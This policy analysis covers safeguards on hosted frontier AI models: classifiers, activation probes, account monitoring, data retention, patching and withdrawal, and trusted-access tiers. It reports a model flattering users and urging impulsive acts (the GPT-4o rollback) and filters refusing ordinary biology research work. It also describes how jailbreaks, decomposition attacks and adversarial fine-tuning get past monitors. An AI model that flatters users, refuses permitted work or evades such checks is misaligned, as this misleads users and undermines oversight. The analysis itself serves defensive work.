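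OpenAI has reported similar numbers for a different filter. According to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*, a monitor for the o3 and o4-mini models blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in a simulation. The simulation did not include users who try again with different wording, and OpenAI relied on human oversight to catch them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but this figure measures the model's trained refusals, which fine-tuning can remove.

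### Do the results hold for tuned models?

Both of Anthropic's papers tested standard Claude models, so neither shows how well the classifiers work on a model that a customer has fine-tuned. Fine-tuning the model doesn't change the classifiers' weights, but it may change the text they have to judge. In *Trojan-Speak* (2026), adversarial fine-tuning made text classifiers of this kind less effective, while probes on the tuned models' activations still detected the harmful content.

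That result favours probes, but a probe is less independent of the customer than a separate classifier is, because it reads the tuned model's activations, which training changes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model made by the developer and a reasoning model trained on another model's outputs. The direction in the activations that separates unsafe prompts from safe ones had turned by 17° to 35° in the successors.

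If the only change were a rotation by an angle θ, the old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two groups. For the reasoning models, that fraction would be 0.82 to 0.86, but the measured fraction was 0.88 to 0.98. The probability that an unsafe prompt scored higher than a safe one changed by at most 0.027 on the main test set and 0.053 on an independent one. Ordinary further training therefore did little harm to the probes, but nobody had trained these successors to defeat a probe, as a malicious customer might try to do.

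In Anthropic's final system, the separate classifier receives only the roughly 5.5% of traffic that the probe passes on. If fine-tuning made the probe less sensitive, the harmful exchanges it missed would never reach the classifier, which fine-tuning cannot affect. A provider that serves tuned models could retest the probe on each one or run the separate classifier on all their traffic, though the second option would lose much of the compute saving from the cascade. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends using activation monitors alongside independent filters on prompts and answers, and advises against relying on text filters alone.

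### From one conversation to many accounts

Even a perfect classifier of single exchanges would miss a harmful project whose parts each look harmless, as Davies and colleagues showed for tuned models. OpenAI and Anthropic now say they see the same problem with their strongest standard models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A user asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A system administrator might ask either question, but seeing both together may help a provider spot an attack.

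A provider has to connect conversations to see such a pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard called safety context, which brings together warning signs from a user's separate conversations. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as high risk. If customers could fine-tune the model, tuning might remove this stricter behaviour, but the flag on the account would remain because it is not in the weights.

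The next step is to compare accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, and that some of it uses login details stolen from legitimate businesses. A sudden change in an account's behavior can be a sign that it was stolen, even though any single request may look normal. Providers can use the same comparisons to look for people collecting answers in bulk for distillation.

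Suspending a customer is more serious than blocking an answer and usually requires human judgement. OpenAI uses both automated detection and human reviewers to identify biological misuse. It suspends accounts and may investigate a user further or notify the police in egregious cases. At Anthropic, staff cannot read stored conversations by default. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a small group of approved reviewers can open them for reasons such as an automated flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

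Neither company has published detection rates for account-level monitoring comparable to those for its classifiers. Such rates would be hard to measure because a provider has few confirmed cases of long-running misuse to test against, whereas it can test a filter on thousands of sample prompts. Each provider sees only what happens on its own service. If someone does part of a project on another company's model, or on an open-weight model at home, the provider has to judge the project from the rest.

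### Customers whose data the provider does not keep

A provider can compare conversations only if someone stores them. OpenAI normally keeps logs of prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but lets approved business customers opt out under an arrangement called zero data retention. Fine-tuning jobs do not qualify for it, so OpenAI can keep a customer's training data until the customer deletes it. Requests to the finished model go through the ordinary chat service, which does qualify. OpenAI may therefore know what data an exempt customer used to train a model but have no record of how the customer used the model.

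Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want the exemption. Some handle privileged legal material or confidential drug-safety reports, and rules limit who may read them. Anthropic nevertheless ended zero retention for its strongest models on June 9, 2026, and required customers to let it store prompts and answers for 30 days. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company called this essential for detecting attacks that span several requests. It also conceded that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

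In August 2026, OpenAI announced an alternative in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. Under its Private Safety Processing, either the customer keeps the conversations on its own servers, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that the customer holds. Automated systems search the conversations for patterns, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any problem. Anthropic followed in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which also leaves the logs with the customer. Its alerts go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic reviews the content. Until that system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use some of its strongest models without data retention.

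Both designs work well when the customer is the victim. A bank whose employee has lost a password will act on an alert. If the customer is the attacker, alerting it achieves nothing, and OpenAI's design works better because OpenAI itself gets at least a limited signal. Anthropic can still withdraw the exemption, and it still has its real-time classifiers, which its *Covered Models* says apply to all traffic. Keeping separate logs for each customer probably also makes it harder to notice one group using several companies' accounts.

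In serious cases, OpenAI can go further by excluding a particular customer from zero retention on some models, storing whatever the classifiers flag, and having staff read it. It gives the customer written notice first, which is fair to an honest business but also warns a dishonest one.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic applies its 30-day retention rule there too. On Amazon's Bedrock and Google's cloud, though, the cloud company keeps the stored data, so an investigation may depend on cooperation between two firms. The rule also covers only the Mythos and Fable models, which customers cannot fine-tune. It does not cover Claude 3 Haiku, the one Claude model that customers could fine-tune in late 2025, so a tuned copy of Haiku falls under whatever retention settings the customer has chosen.

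### Legitimate work that the filters block

An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate among people whose work resembles what the filter is meant to detect. If questions about biology and chemistry made up 1% of traffic and accounted for all the refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the service refused 5% of those questions. The real split is unknown, but the laboratories' own tests also suggest that scientific questions are affected more. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in wrongful refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. The probes that Tsatsos tested flagged between 29% and 42% of a set of harmless prompts written to sound harmful.

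In the OpenAI forum post *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, csernab complained that since GPT-5.6 the company's tools had often refused ordinary work in biology and bioinformatics, such as debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results. The refusal message directed eligible researchers to apply for Trusted Access, a programme that loosens the restrictions for verified users. The user thought it was open only to people in the United States, or at least hard for individuals to get into, and asked whether researchers would have to move to other AI tools. The replies linked to the application form but did not address the complaint about geography.

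One post cannot show how common the problem is, but it fits the way OpenAI has set up its filters. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes three levels of biology content in the safeguards for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. The system blocks direct requests for help with weapons and usually allows basic science. For information between these levels, which could be dangerous but may have a legitimate scientific use, it typically gives only a general answer, although a working biologist will often need a specific one.

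Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and that it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. It promised to keep adjusting the safeguards and to admit more people to its access programmes. But adjusting a classifier's threshold to block less legitimate work also makes it miss more misuse. To reduce both errors, a provider needs a better classifier or more information about who is asking.

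These errors also affect how much safety the filters add. When a researcher or a malicious user gives up on a hosted model and downloads an open one, the provider can no longer monitor them. Unlike the malicious user's departure, the researcher's does not improve safety.

### What a provider learns from misuse it failed to stop

Monitoring is still useful after a harmful answer has reached the user. The provider may have the prompts, answers, times, account details and, for a tuned model, the training data. Investigators can use these to work out what the person was trying to do and how far they got, and police can use them as evidence. Anthropic deletes conversations on its strongest models after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them, so investigators who start later may find only the flagged conversations.

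Logs identify accounts rather than people, which makes attacks harder to attribute. If an attacker used stolen login details, the logs will first identify the account's owner, who is also a victim. The provider can still warn the owner to change passwords, and may be able to link the attack to other accounts that behave in the same way.

Records of misuse also show a provider what attackers are trying. Anthropic reports attempts ranging from ordinary fraud to cyberattacks in which AI agents acted on their own. A provider that finds a new pattern in one account can search the logs it still holds for the same pattern in other accounts, and can use the examples to improve its filters. This can help it catch later attempts even if the first attack succeeded.

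With open weights, investigators must start from whatever the attacker leaves behind. Bengio and colleagues list methods for tracing which model another was derived from and for recognising AI-generated text and images. These methods can help show that someone used a modified open model, but they do not lead to an account that anyone could suspend.

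## Patching and withdrawing a hosted model

When monitoring reveals a failed safeguard, the provider must update an external filter, retrain the base model, roll back to an earlier version, or withdraw access. People call all of these patching, but some take hours and others take weeks. Only filter updates and withdrawal affect copies that customers have already fine-tuned.

### Four ways to correct a model in service

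| Action | Time to take effect | Effect on existing tuned copies |
|---|---|---|
| Update an external filter | Probably hours for a new threshold, weeks for a retrained classifier | Covers every copy whose traffic goes through the filter |
| Retrain the base model | Usually weeks or more | None until the provider retrains or retires each copy |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About a day in the case of GPT-4o | None, because each copy keeps the version the customer started from |
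| Withdraw access | Hours | Covers every copy the provider switches off |

If a filter is separate from the models it protects, a provider can update it once for all of them. Anthropic's Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules with expert advice and retraining the filter. The August update cut redirected biology requests by about 85%, although the filter still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable model. A provider can tighten a filter in the same way that this update loosened one.

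Retraining the base model does not change existing tuned copies. If the base model has weights W and a customer's fine-tuning changes them by Δ, the tuned copy is W + Δ. When the provider later corrects the base model with a further change, P, new customers start from W + P, but the old copy is still W + Δ. The provider could add P to the old copy directly, but two changes made separately may not work together. It is safer to rerun the customer's fine-tuning on the corrected base model, which OpenAI could often do because it keeps training files until the customer deletes them. However, P is also a safeguard in the weights, so the customer's data may undo it, just as fine-tuning undid the original refusals in 2023.

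Rolling back to an earlier model is quicker because that model already exists and the provider knows how it behaves. It helps only if a recent update introduced the fault. It is a poor response to a newly discovered jailbreak because older models are often easier to jailbreak, as Anthropic found when it compared Fable 5 with its predecessors.

Withdrawal is the surest of the four. A provider can switch off one customer's fine-tuned copy, all the fine-tuned copies of one model, or the model itself, and then nobody, including honest customers, can use what it has switched off.

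### Notice periods and the life of a tuned copy

Providers often retire models for commercial reasons, and they do it slowly. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give as little as two weeks for previews. If safety or legal compliance requires a faster retirement, it promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible. OpenAI can therefore withdraw a dangerous model at once under its terms, but the ordinary schedule gives little protection against a weakness that attackers already know about.

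A tuned copy normally stays available as long as its base model, and sometimes slightly longer. OpenAI scheduled two old base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, for shutdown on September 28, 2026, and customers' tuned copies of them for October 23. OpenAI calls models "legacy" when they remain in service but no longer receive updates. A customer's tuned copy of a legacy model can run for months with no prospect of its weights being corrected, so any new protection has to come from the filters.

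Retiring a model also does not always move customers to a safer tuned one. OpenAI recommends GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 as replacements for tuned copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but customers cannot fine-tune either replacement, so most will have to use an untuned model or leave OpenAI.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after users complained that the new version flattered them. In a post the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

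OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday it edited the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o worked from fixed, dated versions, so neither the update nor the rollback should have changed their copies.

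The repair was fast, but OpenAI could have avoided the need for it. Its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update. Hosting also helped spread the fault, because every user of the default model received the update without choosing it. People who run downloaded weights keep their old version until they replace it.

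### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A much larger withdrawal came in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline three days after launch.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as suspected distillation, to the older Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 had its cybersecurity filters lifted and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure, through Project Glasswing.

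Anthropic said it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks of Fable 5's filters altogether, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. An outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short period of testing.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way round some of the filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model into identifying software vulnerabilities, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter on a call with White House officials about something else, and then with Treasury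 Secretary Scott Bessent. They report that the next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the weakness or withdraw the models.

Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on June 12. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a government licence before any foreign national could use either model. This included people abroad, foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would have to disable both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Both were offline by 10 p.m. Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed in service.

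Talks in Washington had stalled by June 16, but on June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all US companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days.

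The main technical change was a new classifier that blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company also promised to give government officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for their tests. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a letter in which Lutnick said the ban was lifted because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks.

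Anthropic withdrew the models in less than five hours, while the new classifier, the testing and the negotiations took 18 days. Anthropic has not said how much of that time the classifier needed, but it could hardly have trained and tested one in 90 minutes, so withdrawal was the only practical way to meet the demand to fix the model or withdraw it. Anthropic could not roll back Fable 5 either, because the model had no earlier version, although customers could switch to Opus 4.8.

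### Was the order justified?

The government's account came mostly from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI. Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, Anthropic refused to fix the problem or pull the model, and the administration acted reluctantly. Other officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking the company to cooperate. But a source close to Anthropic told Fortune that the company had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

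There may have been a more urgent reason for the shutdown. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If they were right, that would largely justify an immediate shutdown. Semafor could not find out the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

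Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit.

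The company ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but some outside opinion supports it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a cybersecurity researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's researchers were asking what any normal defender would ask. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts called on the government to reverse the order.

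In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the government's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee. He testified that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards may still not have been strong enough for this model, but someone in the government would need to explain why.

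Four members of Congress had already asked for that explanation. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) requested the technical evaluations behind the order. It also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem. Kessler confirmed in July that the order had not gone through a review by other departments, and said the law did not require one.

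The legal basis was also uncertain. Export controls usually cover goods, software and technical information that someone hands over, but a user of a hosted model never receives its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Lutnick's letter also cited a regulation about military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreign nationals of every country. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority plausible on its face, though he too doubts that remote use of a model counts as an export.

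On the public evidence, the weakness looks too minor to justify a shutdown of this size. Anthropic's later decisions fit this view, since with Fable 5.1 it began to let users find software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. Most of what the Amazon researchers got the model to do is now permitted. The officials' alarm is still understandable, because Anthropic had warned for months that models of this class were too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, and then a credible partner reported getting past them.

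Part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting a shared scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, but perhaps higher on ease of use. The scale would help a provider choose between adding a filter and withdrawing the model immediately, but it would not require a government to make the same choice.

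### Harm before and after the patch

Providers patch weaknesses that somebody has found, and attackers may find them first. As a rough model, suppose that attackers misuse a weakness r times a day, that the provider takes D days to discover it and F days to fix it. Then

misuse before the fix ≈ r(D + F)

If discovery takes 60 days and a new filter takes 18, attackers have 78 days. Withdrawing the model on the day of discovery cuts this by 23%, to 60 days. Most of the exposure in this example comes before the provider knows of the problem, so faster discovery would help more than faster repair. Anthropic has started a reward programme for people who report cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and is setting up a team to watch for such reports around the clock.

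However, the rate of misuse, r, is unlikely to stay constant. It may rise steeply once a jailbreak circulates online, and a quick withdrawal then prevents much more harm than in the example. Even a late patch to a hosted model ends the exposure, but an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, has no equivalent of F because users can keep the old file.

A patch also cannot recall what a user has already obtained. How much this matters depends on the information. A software vulnerability loses most of its value once the maker has released a fix and customers have installed it, so defenders have a second chance to limit the damage. Instructions for making a toxin stay useful for as long as someone keeps them. The ability to patch a hosted model is therefore a weaker argument for hosting in biology and chemistry than in cybersecurity, and prevention matters more in those two fields.

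A patch may not fix the whole vulnerability, either. Anthropic's 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon reported, and an attacker can look for another. A provider can make that search harder by retraining the classifier to recognise a wider range of attacks, but the retrained classifier will usually block more legitimate work too.

### The risks of a central off switch

A provider can withdraw a hosted model from all its users as well as from an attacker, and so can a government with power over the provider. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to find every internal tool, automated agent and customer service that called the two models, and to disable or reroute them. The law firm warned that companies whose systems automatically adopt the newest model might be especially exposed.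 Switching to another model can also mean repeating tests and checking contracts, so even a short suspension can create work that outlasts it.

The shutdown hurt some of the people it was supposed to protect. Glasswing partners, who had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software, lost the model for two weeks. The way round Fable 5's filters made no difference to them, because Anthropic had lifted the cybersecurity filters on Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also set back the cyber capabilities of American allies. Attackers could still have used any of the other models that did the same work in Anthropic's tests.

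Foreign politicians concluded that they could not rely on American models. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and the internet, and said that those who control another country's infrastructure can unplug it. Governments and companies that share this worry have a reason to prefer open weights, because a foreign government cannot switch them off.

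Someone can also shut off a hosted model for the wrong reasons. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. There is no proof that it was a punishment, but the government did not have to publish its evidence before cutting off a model that, by Anthropic's count, had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A future administration could do the same to a company it disliked, with even less evidence.

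Shevlane responded to worries about concentrated power by saying that governments could set the rules for access. The June episode shows why the rules have to bind the government as well. Rozenshtein wants Congress to create a framework with meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a transparent law and on technical grounds. The process would have to allow for emergencies, since a full review might take longer than an attack. A short suspension that lapses unless officials produce their evidence would let the government act almost as quickly and make abuse harder.

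A provider that knows who its customers are can also withdraw a model from far fewer of them. Lutnick could restore Mythos 5 first because its users were known organisations that he could list, and Tech Policy Press's *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* says the permission also covered their foreign employees. Fable 5's users had to wait until the government lifted the controls entirely, because Anthropic could not tell which of them the order covered.

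## Identity checks and tiers of access

A provider that knows who its customers are can also give some of them more access than the public gets. OpenAI and Anthropic now do this in biology and cybersecurity, where filters strict enough for anonymous users block a lot of professional work. But a check on a customer reveals little beyond identity, and the provider needs to know what the customer will do.

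### What a check can establish

A know-your-customer check may try to establish a customer's identity, institutional standing and purpose.

Identity is the easiest to check. Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, customers show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card to a camera and may also have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and the check typically takes less than five minutes. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, student cards or employee badges. Passing shows that a real person holds a government document, but not where that person works. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) puts the cost of such services at under $2 per user. He values them mainly because they deter some people and leave a trail for investigators.

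Verifying institutional standing takes more work, because the provider has to confirm that an organisation exists, that it does the kind of work it describes, and that the applicant may act on its behalf. A registration number is enough to show that the organisation exists. To confirm what work it does, Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

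No document can prove what a customer intends to do with a model. The provider can ask for a description of the work, check whether it fits what the organisation is known for, and later compare it with what the customer does. But people with valid passports can lie about their plans, scientists at legitimate institutes can have private motives, and plans can change after approval. Identity and standing are evidence of a good purpose only because few malicious people have the right credentials or would risk using them.

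Verifying a customer's identity is still useful when their purpose is unknown, because it makes a ban harder to evade. In the earlier example, an attacker who submitted three fine-tuning jobs had an 82% chance of getting at least one past the auditor. If the provider bans the attacker after the first confirmed alarm and the attacker can't obtain a second identity, that chance falls to 44%.

### OpenAI's programmes for biologists

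OpenAI has three overlapping schemes in biology, all of them for organisations or laboratories rather than private individuals.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Institutions ask their account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers their biosafety controls, security controls and intended use. Approved customers get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, where the standard filters typically allow only general ones. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons or other acute risks and continues to monitor for abuse.

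OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the second scheme, which covers the company's mainline models. Applicants must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, the authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. OpenAI may approve uses such as vaccine development, public-health work, genomics and supervised teaching. The terms do not list the requests that stay blocked. The programme admits only vetted organisations, so the forum user who suspected that individuals would find it hard to get Trusted Access was right.

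Many of the safeguards in this scheme are promises by the customer. The organisation attests that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees the access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. A false statement in the application breaches the contract. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund, and most customers must cover what OpenAI has to pay to third parties if someone uses the credentials in breach of the terms. These terms don't prove anyone's purpose, but they give the institution a financial reason to watch its staff, whom it knows far better than OpenAI does.

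GPT-Rosalind, the third scheme, is a separate family of models for life-science research. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), it launched in April for business customers in the United States and opened to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11. Applicants had to show that their research had a clear public benefit and that they had controls against misuse and restricted access to approved staff on secure systems. The form for the preview, OpenAI's *Request access*, also required the person applying to pass a government ID check.

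OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the family's two current tiers. Discovery gives access to an existing model, Rosalind 5.5, for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research adds the newer, stronger GPT-6 Rosalind Research and requires a further review. Each tier has its own biological safeguards, and OpenAI monitors Research less strictly than Discovery. This makes sense if the review is reliable, but if OpenAI approves the wrong customer, that customer could do more damage with the stronger model while being monitored less closely.

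Both tiers cover internal work only. Users may not share their credentials or offer the model to outsiders through a product or an automated agent. Approval for one laboratory does not extend to the rest of its university, so a university email address is not enough to get access.

### Project Glasswing and the tiers that followed

Anthropic's first large access scheme selected defenders by how much depended on their software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the scheme on April 7, along with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical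 software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

The partners could scan their own code and open-source code for flaws, examine finished programs without the source code, and run penetration tests, authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements before getting access (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. By June, the partners had found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

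Choosing members this way provides a lot of protection with few approvals, but it can't reach all the organisations, researchers and maintainers who need the tools. Anthropic expected there to be hundreds of thousands of them. In October it expanded its application scheme, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and moved the Glasswing members into the highest of three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
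|---|---|---|---|
| Work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, writing exploits and other attack tools | Attack tests on critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also a record of professional security testing | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of work the middle tier blocks |
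| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; reviewed with the US government |

The evidence required for Red Team Access is the best indication of an applicant's purpose. An established testing firm needs one proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for reporting a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic can learn more from that approval than from any identity document, because the approval distinguishes a penetration test from a crime.

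Some things stay off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. The programme loosens only the cybersecurity filters, so the ordinary biology filters still apply to an approved penetration tester. Anthropic requires members to let it store their conversations, unless they already have an exemption, and by default its staff review automated warnings. Customers who want to use the model for their own clients need a separate approval for each service. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let those clients write prompts.

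Anthropic has a parallel programme for biology. R&D World reported in September that it was open by invitation to selected US organisations, but by November life scientists could apply. Both programmes give access to Mythos 5.2, which, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2. A customer's tier is therefore a setting in the surrounding system, which Anthropic can change without retraining the model. A developer that publishes weights cannot offer such tiers.

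### Fine-tuning under trusted access

The published terms of these programmes do not mention fine-tuning. Anthropic does not let customers fine-tune Mythos or Fable, and OpenAI's remaining fine-tuning service covers only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. A verified customer can get looser filters or a specialised model trained by the provider, but cannot train the model further.

This is cautious, but it leaves out combining identity checks with a review of the training data, which could work well. A provider that offered fine-tuning only to verified customers could compare each customer's application with the data they submitted. A reviewer who knew that a job came from a verified biology laboratory could probably have cleared the protein model that Egler and colleagues' auditor mistakenly scored as risky. The same reviewer would have good reason to look more closely if a plant genetics laboratory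 submitted thousands of examples in code.

Letting trusted customers fine-tune a model would also be more dangerous than loosening its filters for them. A trusted customer who misuses a hosted model with loosened filters still has to get past the remaining filters, while one who fine-tunes it can also remove its refusals and may weaken a probe that reads its activations. Any tier that allows fine-tuning would need filters outside the tuned model and closer monitoring than the customer's good standing might seem to justify.

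### Proposals for matching access to users

Wybitul proposes a more general system than either company has built. He argues that many questions are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful, and that a filter can't judge them from the text alone. An attacker can exploit this with a decomposition attack, which splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. In his system, a provider refuses ambiguous questions by default and tells the user which check they must pass to get an answer.

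The provider first sorts content into categories with the help of experts. In Wybitul's example from pathogen research, anyone can read basic information, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier then assigns each answer to a category, and the system checks the user's credentials against that category's requirements. If the classification is uncertain, the provider can answer but keep fuller records, or have someone review the answer first.

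Developers can build the classifier in several ways. Training a separate model for each group of users is robust because the weaker models lack the restricted knowledge, but Wybitul thinks maintaining dozens of models is impractical. GPT-Rosalind shows that a company can maintain separate models on a small scale. Filters outside the model are easier to add, and Anthropic relies on them to separate Mythos from Fable. Wybitul proposes another approach, which nobody has yet tested, of confining each sensitive subject to a small module inside the network so that the system can detect when the model uses that module. An attacker who stopped the module from activating would also lose the knowledge in it.

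Wybitul argues that access controls can be a strict improvement where they unlock only what the provider now refuses, because honest users can ignore the new option and be no worse off. This is right about usefulness, but safety can get worse, since a malicious person who passes the check receives answers that nobody could get before. Wybitul replies that providers can make the check strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. His argument depends on how strict that is, but he gives no evidence about it.

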